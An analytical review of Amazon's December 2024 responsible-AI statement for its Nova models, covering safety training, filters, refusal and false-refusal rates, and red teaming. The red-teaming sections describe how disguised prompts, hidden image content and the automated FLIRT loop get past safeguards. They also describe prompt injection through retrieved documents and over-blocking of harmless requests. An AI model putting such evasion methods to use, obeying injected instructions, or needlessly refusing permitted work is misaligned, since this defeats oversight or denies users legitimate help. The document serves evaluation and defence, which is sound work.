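# "Amazon Nova and Our Commitment to Responsible AI": Amazon's December 2024 Launch Statement

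## What Amazon published, and how to compare the documents

Amazon Nova is a family of generative AI models that Amazon builds and sells through its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). The company announced the first of them on 3 December 2024. The next day it published a launch statement, *Amazon Nova and our commitment to responsible AI*, on its research site, Amazon Science. The statement explains how Amazon tried to make the models safe. It names eight "dimensions" of responsible AI, then describes the company's training methods, filters, tests and watermarks. It gives no test score for any Nova model, so anyone who wants to judge the work has to compare the statement with the other documents Amazon issued then and later.

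### The models

Five models went on sale that day, according to AWS's *Announcing Amazon Nova foundation models available today in Amazon Bedrock* (2024):

- Nova Micro reads text and writes text, and is the quickest of the family to respond.
- Nova Lite reads text, images and video and writes text, at a very low price.
- Nova Pro takes the same inputs as Lite but handles harder work, including tasks in which the model has to operate other software in several steps.
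- Nova Canvas generates and edits images.
- Nova Reel generates short videos from a written prompt, with or without a starting image.

Customers reach all five models through Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service that offers models from Amazon and other companies through a single programming interface. AWS's longer launch post, *Introducing Amazon Nova foundation models*, describes how a customer requests access in the Bedrock console, then either types into a test page or sends requests from their own program. Amazon does not release the models' weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model does), so outsiders can study only the models' outputs.

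Amazon published a separate announcement for general readers, which listed a sixth model, Nova Premier, and promised it for the first quarter of 2025. Premier arrived in April, and Amazon (2025) published its report on the model on 30 April, as an addendum to the report on the first five. Stanford researchers later used Premier to score Amazon's openness. A second generation has followed, Nova 2, which includes new versions of Lite and Pro, a speech-to-speech model and a model that produces both text and images.

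### The documents

The two AWS posts are for developers and cover prices, speed, regions and sample code. The longer one also has a few sentences on safety, in which AWS promises a watermark on every generated image and video, and measures against misinformation, child sexual abuse material and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) risks. The current version of that post includes tables of benchmark results that AWS added on 23 April 2025. Amazon's general announcement has two sentences on responsible AI, one of which refers readers to the service cards.

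A service card is meant to help customers decide whether a model suits a job. AWS describes the cards as a single place to find intended uses, limitations, design choices and advice on getting good performance. One card covers Micro, Lite and Pro, while Canvas and Reel have one each. The cards also contain some test results.

The technical report is the longest of the documents. Most of it compares the models' abilities with those of competitors, and its fifth section covers responsible AI. Amazon Science refers readers to the report for more detail, but the report and the launch statement each include details missing from the other. Amazon names the outside firms that attacked the models only in the technical report, which is also the only place it mentions curating the pre-training data for these objectives. It lists the languages of its test sets and explains where the data for one of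 its reward models came from only in the launch statement.

The technical report was already out when the launch statement appeared, but the wording compared below comes from the copy on the public preprint server, which is dated 17 March 2025. The responsible-AI section in that copy appears to be the unrevised December text, though small changes of wording are possible. In it Amazon still promises a watermark detector "soon after launch", although the launch was more than three months earlier, and the web pages cited there have access dates in November 2024.

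### Eight dimensions, defined twice

Both documents use the same eight headings but define them differently. The last column shows what each heading covers in practice, based on what Amazon reports doing under it.

| Dimension | Launch statement | Technical report | Governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | "Misuse and harmful system outputs should be deterred" | "Preventing harmful system output and misuse" | Model behaviour |
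| Fairness | "Results should be of consistent quality across different groups of stakeholders" | "Considering impacts on different groups of stakeholders" | Model behaviour |
| Veracity and robustness | The system "should produce the correct outputs", even with unexpected or hostile inputs | "Achieving correct system outputs", under the same conditions | Model behaviour |
| Controllability | The system should have "mechanisms for monitoring and steering its behavior" | "Having mechanisms to monitor and steer AI system behavior" | Model behaviour |
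| Privacy and security | Data and models "should be appropriately obtained, used, and protected" | "Appropriately obtaining, using, and protecting data and models" | Model behaviour and data |
| Explainability | "System outputs should be explainable and understandable" | "Understanding and evaluating system outputs" | Process |
| Governance | Best practices should enter the AI supply chain, among providers and deployers alike | "Incorporating best practices into the AI supply chain", for the same two groups | Process |
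| Transparency | Stakeholders "should be able to make informed choices" about engaging with the system | "Enabling stakeholders to make informed choices" about the same thing | Disclosure |

Five of the pairs differ almost only in grammar. The difference matters most for fairness. A tester can measure the launch statement's "consistent quality" by running the same task for several groups of people and comparing scores for the answers, whereas a developer could satisfy the technical report's "considering impacts" just by discussing them. Explainability differs in a similar way, as the launch statement describes a property the outputs should have and the technical report describes an activity of the people who build the system. On safety, the technical report is stronger, because preventing harm is harder than deterring it. Neither document is stronger throughout, so a customer who wants to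 hold Amazon to a definition should specify which document it comes from.

Amazon says five dimensions govern model behaviour: safety, fairness, controllability, veracity and robustness, and privacy and security. Privacy and security also covers data handling, such as access controls and the removal of some personal information before training. The other three dimensions are governance, explainability and transparency. Amazon describes design reviews and staff training under governance. Under explainability, it describes research methods that its developers use to understand the models, and a tool for customers. Transparency, in the technical report, mostly means watermarks and attached records of origin for images and video. The launch statement defines explainability and governance but gives no further detail on either.

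Amazon used two kinds of training for the five behavioural dimensions. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model on example requests paired with the answers they want, which makes those answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and pick the better one, and developers train the model to produce the kind of answer people pick. Usually, they first use the human choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score any answer, so that they don't have to ask a person every time.

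Amazon later set out the sequence for Nova Premier in Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, a questionnaire from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Pre-training came first, then SFT, then the reward model, then a final round of alignment. The reward model's training minimised a "pairwise cross-entropy loss". In its usual form that is

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

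and r is the score the reward model gives an answer. If it scores both answers alike, the loss is about 0.69. If it puts the preferred answer two points ahead, the loss drops to 0.13, and if it puts it two points behind, the loss rises to 2.13. Training pushes the scores towards agreement with the people who did the choosing. For the final round Amazon named two methods. Proximal policy optimisation has the model write answers and moves it in small steps towards the ones that score well. Direct preference optimisation skips the scoring and learns from the pairs of answers themselves.

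All of this makes a model follow the preferences of whoever labelled the data. Only tests can show whether those preferences were good and how far the model absorbed them.

### Four questions to put to a claim

A reader can ask the same four things of nearly any sentence in a document like the launch statement.

1. **Procedure:** does the company describe what it did closely enough for someone else to repeat it?
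2. **Result:** does it report what came out?
3. **Threshold:** does it say what result would have counted as a failure?
4. **Outside check:** did anyone independent of the company test the claim?

Amazon Science writes that the company supplied a reward model specific to responsible AI for RLHF, "trained on internally annotated data across all responsible-AI dimensions".

Amazon says that the labelling happened in-house and what it was for, but not how many examples there were or how much weight it gave this reward model relative to others that reward helpfulness. When Stanford CRFM asked in 2025 for the instructions Amazon gives the people who produce such data, and for their pay and location, Amazon replied that it does not disclose them. The phrase "all responsible-AI dimensions" is also odd. An annotator can mark an answer as unsafe or unfair, but it is hard to see how they would mark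 one for governance, which Amazon defines in terms of the supply chain. Either the phrase is loose or Amazon used a labelling scheme it has not explained.

Amazon gives no results for this reward model. The natural measure would be the rate of harmful answers with and without it. The Stanford questionnaire has an item for this kind of before-and-after comparison, and Amazon answered "Not disclosed" for Premier.

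There is also no threshold for the reward model. For Premier, Amazon could point to its Frontier Model Safety Framework, which limits how dangerous a model's abilities may become in CBRN weapons, offensive hacking and the automation of AI research. A reward model could fail without the system approaching those limits.

Amazon also doesn't mention any outside check of the reward model. It hired outside firms to attack the models, but attacks on a finished model cannot show how much the reward model affected its behaviour.

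The answers are one partial yes and three noes. That isn't enough reason to doubt the claim, since reward models are a standard technique and Amazon has no obvious reason to claim one falsely. But we don't know whether this one made a difference. The questions also suit some claims better than others. A threshold matters little for the statement that Canvas attaches a record of origin to its images, which anyone with an image file can check.

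### Stanford's score for Amazon's disclosures

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an outside assessment by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), scored Amazon and twelve other companies on how much they disclose, using 100 indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model, its risks and its release, and 36 concern its use after release. The team approached 23 companies, and Amazon was one of seven that agreed to write their own submission. Two team members scored every indicator separately, agreed 89.4 per cent of the time, and discussed the rest. Companies could then contest their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by nearly ten points.

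Amazon scored 39, slightly below the mean of just under 41. IBM scored highest with 95, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Amazon had scored 12 in 2023, the lowest score in the index's history, and 41 in 2024. Scores are only roughly comparable across years because Wan and colleagues rewrote most of the test for 2025, with 55 new indicators and only nine unchanged.

On the item-by-item sheet, Amazon earned 6 of 34 points for resources, 15 of 30 for the model and 18 of 36 for use. It got full marks for telling customers about safeguards they can apply, and no points for disclosing the properties of its training data or the model's impact. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the index's summary page, also lists Amazon among six companies with no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. Selling to businesses does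 not explain why Amazon disclosed so little, since the other three companies the team counted as focused on business customers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, took the top three places with an average score of 78.

The score is a limited guide to the launch statement for two reasons. First, the team scored Nova Premier, which came out almost five months after the first models, although Amazon's answers draw on the same technical report and repeat much of the launch statement's account of training and filters. Second, the index awards points for disclosing information, whatever that information is, so Amazon earned a point for stating that it does not coordinate evaluations with any government body.

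Several indicators come close to the four questions, so their individual scores are more useful here than the total. Amazon got points for listing its safeguards and matching them to risks, and for publishing risk thresholds. It got a point for naming the outside parties it had hired to evaluate risks, but missed a related one because it did not disclose the terms of their work, including any say Amazon had over publication. It got no points for results. Amazon had given Stanford CRFM figures for dangerous knowledge, hacking ability and responses to harmful prompts, but the scorers decided these covered too few of the risks it had listed. For fairness, robustness and privacy, Amazon wrote that it reports no quantitative benchmarks. The most measurable promise in the launch statement, "consistent quality across different groups", therefore has no published measurement for what was then Amazon's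 most capable model.

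## Training and filtering the models, and measuring what they refuse

Amazon can stop a harmful request to a Nova text model at three points. A moderation model first checks the request, the main model may decline to answer, and another moderation model checks any answer. Most of Amazon's published scores measure the whole system, so they don't show how much each part contributes.

### The path of a request

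Suppose someone asks Canvas for "an image of a pop star with no clothes", one of AWS's own examples of a prompt that should produce an error message. The service card for the image model, AWS's *Amazon Nova Canvas* (2025), lists five steps:

1. Canvas receives the prompt and the customer's settings.
2. Filters check the prompt. If one triggers, the customer gets no image.
3. If none triggers, the model generates an image.
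4. More filters check the image.
5. If none of those triggers, the customer receives it.

The pop star request should end at step 2. If unusual wording gets it past the input filters, the output filters can still check the image. They can also catch a nude that an innocent prompt happens to produce.

AWS's *Amazon Nova Reel* (2025), the card for Reel, describes the same path for video requests. AWS's *Amazon Nova 2 Lite* (2025), the card for a second-generation model, describes an extra step for text requests. Between the input filter and the model, the system may search the web for material to add to the prompt. Bedrock also runs automated abuse detection, which compares customers' images with known child sexual abuse material. AWS blocks a match and may report it to the authorities.

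Amazon's documents differ on what the input filter looks for. Amazon Science lists malicious, insecure or "inappropriate" material, plus attempts to get round the model's training. The technical report, *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), says "illegal" instead of "inappropriate", which is much narrower. The customer guidelines in AWS's *Responsible use* are closer to the broad version. They cover content that promotes violence, malware or child abuse, but also profanity and the use or trade of tobacco and alcohol, which, read literally, includes a wine merchant's advertisement. AWS advises customers whose prompts are blocked to check them against the guidelines and reword them.

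### What went into the training

Amazon pre-trained the models on text in more than 200 languages, with an emphasis on 15. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* says Amazon curated this data with the behavioural dimensions in mind, but Amazon doesn't explain what it removed or added. Curation at this stage can limit what a model learns, whereas later training mostly changes how the model uses what it has learned.

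For supervised fine-tuning, Amazon wrote demonstrations in several languages, some with a single exchange and some with several. The longer ones are useful because a harmful purpose may only become clear in a user's third or fourth message. Amazon also had to decide how many of these safety demonstrations to mix with ordinary ones. Too few would leave the model answering requests it should decline, and too many would make it decline harmless requests that look like harmful ones. The technical report mentions "helpfulness/harmfulness studies" for choosing the mix. Such a study would normally train several versions of the model on different mixes and compare how useful and how harmful their answers are. Amazon doesn't give the proportions it tried or the results.

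The preference data for the next stage included examples from earlier evaluations. When a test or red-teaming exercise exposed a weakness, staff collected similar examples for later rounds of training. This is a sensible way to fix known faults, but it makes the test scores harder to interpret. Amazon also added red-teaming examples to its benchmarks, so the training data and the test questions come partly from the same discoveries. Amazon says that updating the benchmarks prevented overfitting, where a model learns the test instead of the skill. Updating does help, but a good score could still mean mainly that the model has learned to handle faults Amazon already knew about. Amazon doesn't describe a separate set of failures that it kept out of training.

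Some of this training probably applied only to the models that write text. In the cards for Canvas and Reel, AWS lists curated pre-training data, supervised fine-tuning and safety-filter tuning, but not human feedback. In the Nova 2 Lite card, it also lists human feedback. Amazon doesn't make this distinction in the launch statement. Canvas and Reel also can't write refusals, so they presumably depend more on their filters than the text models do.

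### Amazon's filters and the customer's

Amazon Science cites faster response to new threats as one reason for having separate moderation models. A moderation model only decides whether to pass or block content. If users discover a new trick, engineers can train it on examples of the trick, or lower the score at which it blocks, and then test that one decision. Changing the main model requires more training, which could affect its answers on any subject, so engineers would have to retest everything from translation to coding.

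A filter doesn't change the main model, so if a request gets past the input filter and the output filter misses the result, the user receives whatever the model produced. Because filters are updated frequently, a score can also go out of date while the model stays the same. AWS dates each card for a particular release and says it periodically reassesses the Canvas and Reel filters.

The launch statement describes these built-in filters under the heading "Guardrails", which could be confused with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a separate product that customers set up themselves. Customers can use Bedrock Guardrails to filter harmful content, block topics they choose and redact personal information, and they can apply the same rules to several models. A bank might use it to stop a chatbot from giving investment advice, which Amazon has no reason to block for everyone.

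Customers can't configure or turn off the built-in filters on Canvas and Reel. In October 2025, AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025) announced that Lite and Pro customers whose business needs sensitive material can apply to adjust the settings in four domains: safety, sensitive content, fairness and security. Controls that protect children and preserve privacy stay fixed. At launch, the option was available only in AWS's Northern Virginia region. Customers who loosen these settings can't rely on scores measured with the default settings.

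### Why one score is not enough

Amazon measures what it calls adherence and false refusals. Adherence is how reliably the system behaves as the rules require, for instance by declining a harmful request. A false refusal happens when the system blocks a harmless request. A filter could achieve perfect adherence by blocking every request, or avoid all false refusals by blocking none. Most filters give each request a risk score and block those above a threshold, so moving the threshold improves one figure and worsens the other. Both figures are therefore needed to judge how well a filter distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

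Amazon Science reports that the company built targeted test sets to measure the models' adherence on each dimension, and larger sets "designed to mimic actual use" to measure false refusals. In-house annotators wrote examples for each dimension, and specialists contributed hostile prompts on security and controllability. The sets contain text and images, and include both single questions and longer conversations.

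Besides English, Amazon lists eight test languages: German, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Japanese, Hindi and Arabic. The list omits six of the 15 languages Amazon emphasised in pre-training: Dutch, Hebrew, Korean, Russian, Chinese and Turkish. Amazon may have tested these six elsewhere, but the launch statement gives customers who use them no assurance. The gap is wider for less common languages. AWS says in the Nova 2 Lite card that the model supports more than 200 languages but that its guardrails are intended for only 15.

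Neither the launch statement nor the responsible-AI section of the technical report gives a score from any of these tests.

### The public datasets

The launch statement does give details of datasets that Amazon has built, alone or with others, and made public. Most of them predate Nova.

| Dataset | What it is | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| BOLD | More than 23,000 English sentence openings about professions, gender, race, religion and political ideology | Bias and toxicity in how a model finishes them |
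| TANGO | A test set concerning transgender and nonbinary people | Misgendering, and toxic replies to someone who discloses their gender |
| Multi-VALUE | Rules that rewrite standard American English in 50 dialects, using 189 linguistic features | Whether a model does worse on some dialects |
| INVITE | A method for generating questions that contain a false assumption | Whether a model notices the mistake |
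| FEVER | A series of shared tasks on checking factual claims | Factual accuracy and the retrieval of evidence |
| LLM-PIEval | Attacks hidden in documents that a model retrieves | Whether a model obeys instructions from those documents |
| FedMultimodal | A benchmark for federated learning, in which many devices train a model without pooling their data | How well training copes with missing or wrong data |

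One question in INVITE is which part of Canada the village of Szczekarków is in. The village is in Poland, so a model should correct the question, and it fails if it names a Canadian province. In LLM-PIEval, a user asks a harmless question and the system fetches documents to help answer it. One of them contains an attacker's instruction to use a sensitive function, such as one connected to a bank. The model passes if it answers the user's question without using that function.

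Amazon Science describes these datasets but does not report how Nova did on any of them. The technical report lists BOLD among the public benchmarks Amazon used during development, along with RealToxicityPrompts, which tests whether a model continues a piece of text in a toxic way, and MM-SafetyBench, which pairs harmful questions with images. It gives no scores for these either, although it has pages of results on mathematics, coding and document reading, many with margins of error.

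The datasets also leave out much of what a customer would want to know about refusals. Amazon assigns them to three dimensions: fairness, veracity and robustness, and privacy and security. It assigns none to safety, so even a full set of results would not show how often Nova refuses to help with something dangerous. FedMultimodal tests a way of training models and would reveal little about a finished chatbot.

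### The scores in the service cards

AWS announced service cards for the first Nova models in December 2024, but the Canvas and Reel figures below come from later editions of the cards. The Reel figures are for version 1.1, which can make videos of up to two minutes, while the version Amazon launched made six-second clips. The Canvas and Reel scores are therefore evidence about the filters in July 2025 and only indirect evidence about the system in the launch statement. The Nova 2 Lite scores date from December 2025 and are for a later model.

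| Model | Edition of the card | Harmful prompts in the test | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canvas | 2 July 2025 | About 3,000 | 98.8% | 98.1% on each of two sets |
| Reel 1.1 | 16 July 2025 | About 1,300 | 96.4% | 92.1% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 2 December 2025 | About 6,400 | Over 98% (safe responses) | No figure |

Canvas blocked 98.1 per cent of about 3,000 toxic prompts, and Reel 1.1 blocked 95.8 per cent of a separate set of about 3,400. Nova 2 Lite responded safely to more than 95 per cent of about 8,500 prompts. For anyone choosing Micro, Lite or Pro, the card covering those models is a better guide than results from an image filter or a later text model.

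All the harmful and toxic prompts come from Amazon's own unpublished sets, so outsiders can't judge how hard they were. The sets are at least large enough for chance to matter little. For its capability tests, Amazon calculates a 95 per cent margin of error as

margin = 1.96 × √(S(1 − S) / N)

where S is the score and N the number of questions. Applied to the harmful prompts, this gives about 0.4 percentage points either way for Canvas and 1.0 for Reel. The formula accounts only for luck in drawing the sample. If Amazon's prompts are more obvious than the ones real users write, the true rate could be far outside those margins. A disguised request is harder again.

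The Canvas card also includes some of the fairness measurements that Amazon did not provide for Premier. AWS reports that the system blocked 97.3 per cent of biased output on a set drawn from red teaming. When prompts for retail images needed a human face but didn't specify a gender, the model drew women 52 per cent of the time. In each of 14 occupations, including judge and cashier, the gap between the sexes was below 5 per cent. These results concern who appears in the pictures and don't establish that different groups of customers get equally good results, which is how the launch statement defines fairness.

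### What the percentages mean for 10,000 requests

A block rate of 98.8 per cent and a pass rate of 98.1 per cent both sound close to perfect. But harmless requests are usually far more common than harmful ones, so a small error rate on them produces many more mistakes. Take 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful and 9,900 harmless, and assume the rates in the cards hold:

- Canvas lets through 1.2 per cent of the 100 harmful requests, or about 1, and blocks 1.9 per cent of the 9,900 harmless ones, or about 188.
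- Reel lets through 3.6 per cent of the harmful requests, or about 4, and blocks 7.9 per cent of the harmless ones, or about 782.

Canvas blocks about 287 requests in all, and roughly two in three of them are harmless. For Reel, the share is nearly nine in ten. If only 10 of the 10,000 requests were harmful, about 95 per cent of those Canvas blocked would be harmless. A customer who sees a blocked request therefore shouldn't assume that the user intended harm.

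Reel blocks a smaller share of harmful requests than Canvas and refuses a larger share of harmless ones. A stricter threshold can't explain both differences, since it would have raised the share of harmful requests blocked. Either Reel's filters are less able to tell the two kinds of request apart, or Amazon gave Reel harder tests.

The false-refusal figures are the weaker half of this evidence. AWS tested Canvas on one-, two- and three-word sequences from MS-COCO, a public collection of captioned everyday photographs, and on an in-house set of common nouns and short phrases. It tested Reel only on an in-house set of common nouns and phrases. AWS doesn't give the size of any of these sets, so outsiders can't calculate a margin of error. Real prompts can also be much longer. Canvas accepts up to 1,024 characters, and a prompt for an advertisement may describe a setting, several people and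 their clothes. Longer prompts contain more words that could trigger a filter. A list of common nouns will also include few of the hard cases, which tend to be requests such as a medical illustration, a lingerie catalogue or a war scene for a history book.

The test could also overstate how often the models block harmless prompts, because a single word such as "shoot" is ambiguous. A model might accept a full sentence about a fashion shoot but block the word alone. Still, I expect ordinary business prompts to be harder for Reel than common nouns, and it already blocks about one in thirteen of its harmless test prompts.

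Some test sets are closer to real use. Amazon described its own in the launch statement, and AWS says in the Nova 2 Lite card that it tests with the non-toxic part of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with a chatbot. AWS gives no result from that test, so readers can't tell whether the figure of over 98 per cent for Nova 2 Lite means that the model is good at recognising harm or just that it refuses a lot.

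Every score in this comparison is Amazon's own. A customer who wants to compare Nova with other companies' models on plainly harmful requests needs a test that uses the same prompts for all of them. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, is meant for this purpose.

### Ergo, and filters that stay behind

Outsiders may no longer be able to repeat the Canvas test. AWS's *Nova Canvas*, a page in the Bedrock documentation, lists the model as legacy in certain regions and gives 30 September 2026 as its end-of-life date. Amazon has also begun to release a model in a way that makes Amazon's hosted filters optional.

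On 1 December 2026 Amazon (2026) announced Ergo, a model for software engineering and other long office tasks, and released its weights. The weights are available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under Amazon's own licence. Ergo has 598 billion parameters, so running it takes powerful hardware, but many companies have that. Millward (2026) reported in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that customers can also use it through Bedrock.

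The two routes differ in who controls the safeguards. When AWS hosts a model, it can check each request and answer. A downloaded copy has no safeguards beyond the behavior it learned in training, unless whoever runs it adds filters. They can also train it further, which may weaken its refusals, even unintentionally. For customers who adapt Nova 2 Lite, AWS uses a method meant to preserve the model's safety training, and still tells them to test the result. People who retrain Ergo on their own machines don't have to use such a method or test the result.

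A score like Canvas's 98.8 per cent, measured with the filters running, would therefore be a poor guide to how a downloaded copy of Ergo behaves. More useful figures would be how often the model, run without filters, complies with harmful requests, and how much that rate changes after some ordinary fine-tuning.

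## Red teaming by staff, outside experts and another model

A static benchmark gives a model a fixed list of prompts, most of which openly state what the user wants. It therefore shows little about how the model responds when someone disguises a request it has already refused. Red teamers attack the model before others do, to find which disguises work.

Amazon Science describes one way Amazon measured this. Testers took prompts that the models had already refused, rewrote them to hide their purpose, and recorded the results. This design is sensible because the models had refused the original prompt, so a harmful answer to the rewritten one is probably due to the disguise. Amazon doesn't say what share of the rewritten prompts produced harmful answers.

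### Attacks by Amazon's own staff

Amazon's staff compiled known attack techniques, expanded them with the help of Amazon's own models, defined sub-techniques, and then ran automated attacks. According to *The Amazon Nova Family of Models*, the people involved were trained data analysts and subject specialists. They varied the wording, structure, and medium of each prompt, and judged each variation by whether it produced a prohibited answer, how likely it was to work, and whether it was new to that version of the model.

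The staff ended up with more than 300 techniques in seven categories. They tried these singly and in combination, across several languages and media. In some attacks they hid hostile content inside an innocent-looking picture. Amazon also treats a picture as a risk if its text contradicts the scene, since a model that processes both has to reconcile them.

A count of 300 techniques is evidence of breadth, but it depends on how finely the staff divided them. The same technique in eight languages could count as one or eight. No one can test every combination either, because 300 techniques make 44,850 possible pairs, and adding a third technique or a second language makes many more.

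The count also doesn't show how often the attacks worked. If a technique succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A technique that works once in 100 attempts gives an attacker who tries it 100 times a 63 per cent chance of getting through. For the launch models, Amazon did not publish the success rate for each technique, the number of attempts or the change after its fixes. A reader would need all three to judge the models' resistance.

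### Four outside testers

Amazon says it used outside testers partly because it had made a voluntary commitment to the White House to test the safety and security of its models. It doesn't name the testers in the launch statement, but it describes the work of four of them in the technical report.

| Tester | Subject | Design |
|---|---|---|
| ActiveFence, an AI safety and content moderation firm | Harmful content and security | More than 9,700 hostile prompts in 20 categories |
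| Deloitte, whose team was formerly the firm Gryphon Scientific | Biological weapons | 30 questions, with answers graded for accuracy and for usefulness to an attacker |
| Gomes Group, Carnegie Mellon University | Chemistry | 39 hazardous and 362 common chemicals, 1,810 prompts about hazard ratings, and two manual exercises |
| Nemesys Insights, a national security risk firm | Radiological and nuclear threats | 8 experts, two teams, two scenarios and a 6-hour planning cycle, followed by further studies |

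ActiveFence ran the broadest test, with an average of about 485 prompts per category. The firm, which now trades as Alice, gives its own account in *How Alice Helps Amazon Build Safer Models* (Berger, 2025). Berger writes that combining automated and manual testing lets clients fix weaknesses within hours or days, down from six to eight weeks. This is a vendor's claim about speed, and Berger gives no figures for what the testers found.

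Deloitte's panel was small but allowed close reading, and the team returned to the questions that had drawn "potentially concerning information". At least some answers seem to have worried the graders, though Amazon doesn't say how many. Thirty questions are too few to show that failures are rare. Even if all 30 answers had been safe, a failure rate of nearly 10 per cent on similar questions would still have been plausible.

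The largest set of chemistry prompts, 1,810 in total, concerns the NFPA diamond, a label that warns emergency crews how dangerous a chemical is. That works out to five prompts for each of the 362 common chemicals. A correct answer is useful to a firefighter, so this part measured knowledge of chemical safety more than willingness to help an attacker. Amazon reports that accuracy was consistent between single questions and longer conversations but does not give the accuracy. The work on the 39 hazardous substances, which include chemical warfare agents, and the manual exercises bear more directly on misuse. In those exercises, the group explored whether a user could assemble something dangerous from separate requests, in one case about purchasing and in the other about mixing chemicals remotely.

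At Nemesys, experts with operational and technical knowledge drew up threat plans, one involving a radioactive source and the other the transport of highly enriched uranium. Two teams working on two scenarios can reveal unexpected ways the model could help, but they are too few to measure how much it improves a plan.

Amazon describes the procedure for these tests fairly well. However, it gives almost no results in either document and does not state a level of failure that would have stopped the release.

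The two accounts also differ on who tested what. In the launch statement, Amazon lists "model deception capabilities" among the subjects on which it worked with outside companies, but the responsible-AI section of the technical report doesn't describe any tests of these. That section mentions a partnership, absent from the launch statement, with METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to enrich the objectives for controllability. The deception tests may have been part of that partnership, but Amazon doesn't connect them.

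### A model that writes the attacks

People can write only so many attacks, so Amazon also set one language model to attack another. It adapted the method from FLIRT (feedback loop in-context red teaming), which its researchers Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues introduced in *FLIRT* (2023) and presented at a conference in November 2024, a month before the Nova launch. The Nova version works like this:

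1. Human evaluators identify prompts that cause trouble and sort them by responsible-AI dimension. These are the seeds.
2. For each dimension, an attacking model called the red-LM receives some seeds and a set of instructions, and writes new prompts in the same vein. It learns from the examples in front of it, without any retraining.
3. The Nova model responds to the new prompts, and Amazon evaluates the responses.
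4. Prompts that drew a prohibited response become seeds for the next round.

Amazon extended the loop to longer conversations, other languages and other media, and also used it to look for false refusals.

The results depend on which examples the loop keeps. Mehrabi and colleagues tried several rules. In the one that was usually most effective, the program tries a successful new prompt in the place of each existing example, and keeps whichever list has the highest score:

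Score(X) = λ₁O₁(X) + λ₂O₂(X) + …

X is the list of examples. Each O measures one aim, such as success against the target or variety among the prompts, and each λ is that aim's weight. If success is the only aim, a new prompt replaces the weakest example if the new prompt scores higher. For example, if the list has scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, a new prompt scoring 0.6 would replace the example at 0.4.

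The researchers ran 1,000 rounds from each of three sets of seeds. They compared FLIRT with an earlier automated method that draws its examples from one large batch of prompts and doesn't update them as it goes. Each figure is the share of attacks that produced unsafe output.

| Target | Earlier method | FLIRT with scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, an image generator | 33.6% | 85.2% |
| Stable Diffusion at its strongest safety setting | 14.1% | 41.0% |
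| GPT-Neo, a text model | 9.9% | 50.9% |

These targets were already old when Nova launched, so the rates don't estimate Nova's. The loop's tendency to repeat itself matters more for judging Amazon's pipeline. Against one version of Stable Diffusion, the loop succeeded 90.8 per cent of the time, but only 30.8 per cent of its prompts were unique. A high success rate can therefore mean that the loop keeps exploiting one weakness. Adding variety as a second aim helps but lowers the success rate somewhat.

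Second, a prompt can be mildly worded and still work as an attack. When the researchers also rewarded mild wording, the share of toxic prompts aimed at ordinary Stable Diffusion fell from 82.7 to 6.7 per cent, and 53.6 per cent of attacks still worked. A filter that checks only the prompt would miss many of these, which is a good reason for Amazon to filter the output as well.

The method's scoring is a weak point. The automatic classifiers that decide whether an output is unsafe also steer the search, so the loop could learn to exploit their mistakes. Mehrabi and colleagues flipped 20 per cent of the classifiers' labels at random, and the attack still succeeded 77.6 per cent of the time. But random errors disrupt the search less than consistent ones, such as always mistaking a certain kind of harmless picture for an unsafe one.

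Amazon Science claims that FLIRT outperforms existing methods in "both image-to-text and text-to-text settings", but "image-to-text" appears to be a slip for "text-to-image". Mehrabi and colleagues tested text-to-text models and text-to-image models, which turn a description into a picture. Nova Lite and Pro do the reverse when they describe a photograph, so a reader who takes "image-to-text" literally would think that Amazon had published evidence for FLIRT on models like those two.

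### Thresholds for release

In May 2024, Amazon endorsed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made at the Seoul summit (AWSInsider, 2024). Companies that signed agreed to set thresholds above which they would consider a model's risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. They aimed to publish their frameworks in time for a summit in France in February 2025. Amazon put the first Nova models on sale in December 2024, before that target date, without a published threshold.

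Amazon issued its Frontier Model Safety Framework in February 2025. A model crosses one of its three thresholds if it can do the following:

- **CBRN weapons:** give expert-level, interactive instruction that would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon.
- **Offensive cyber operations:** enable a moderately skilled attacker to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation.
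- **Automated AI research:** replace human researchers and fully automate the research, development and deployment of models that pose severe risks.

For the first two, the model must also provide "material uplift", meaning more help than the person could get from an internet search or existing tools. An uplift study measures this by comparing people who have the model with people who don't.

These thresholds are high: a model could get a novice most of the way to building a weapon, or automate most but not all of AI research, without reaching them. Amazon attaches no numbers to words like "reliably" and "material", so someone still has to judge whether a model meets the thresholds.

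The Framework requires a "maximal capability evaluation" to establish the most the model can do, then a "safeguards evaluation" to establish whether the protections are adequate. Amazon can still release a model that crosses a threshold, but it must first add safeguards, test them and get senior leaders' approval. Amazon promised to publish information about these evaluations in connection with each launch.

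### What the tests of Nova Premier found

In July 2025, about two months after Premier went on sale, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues published detailed results in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*. They work on Amazon's responsible-AI team and concluded that Premier was safe for public release.

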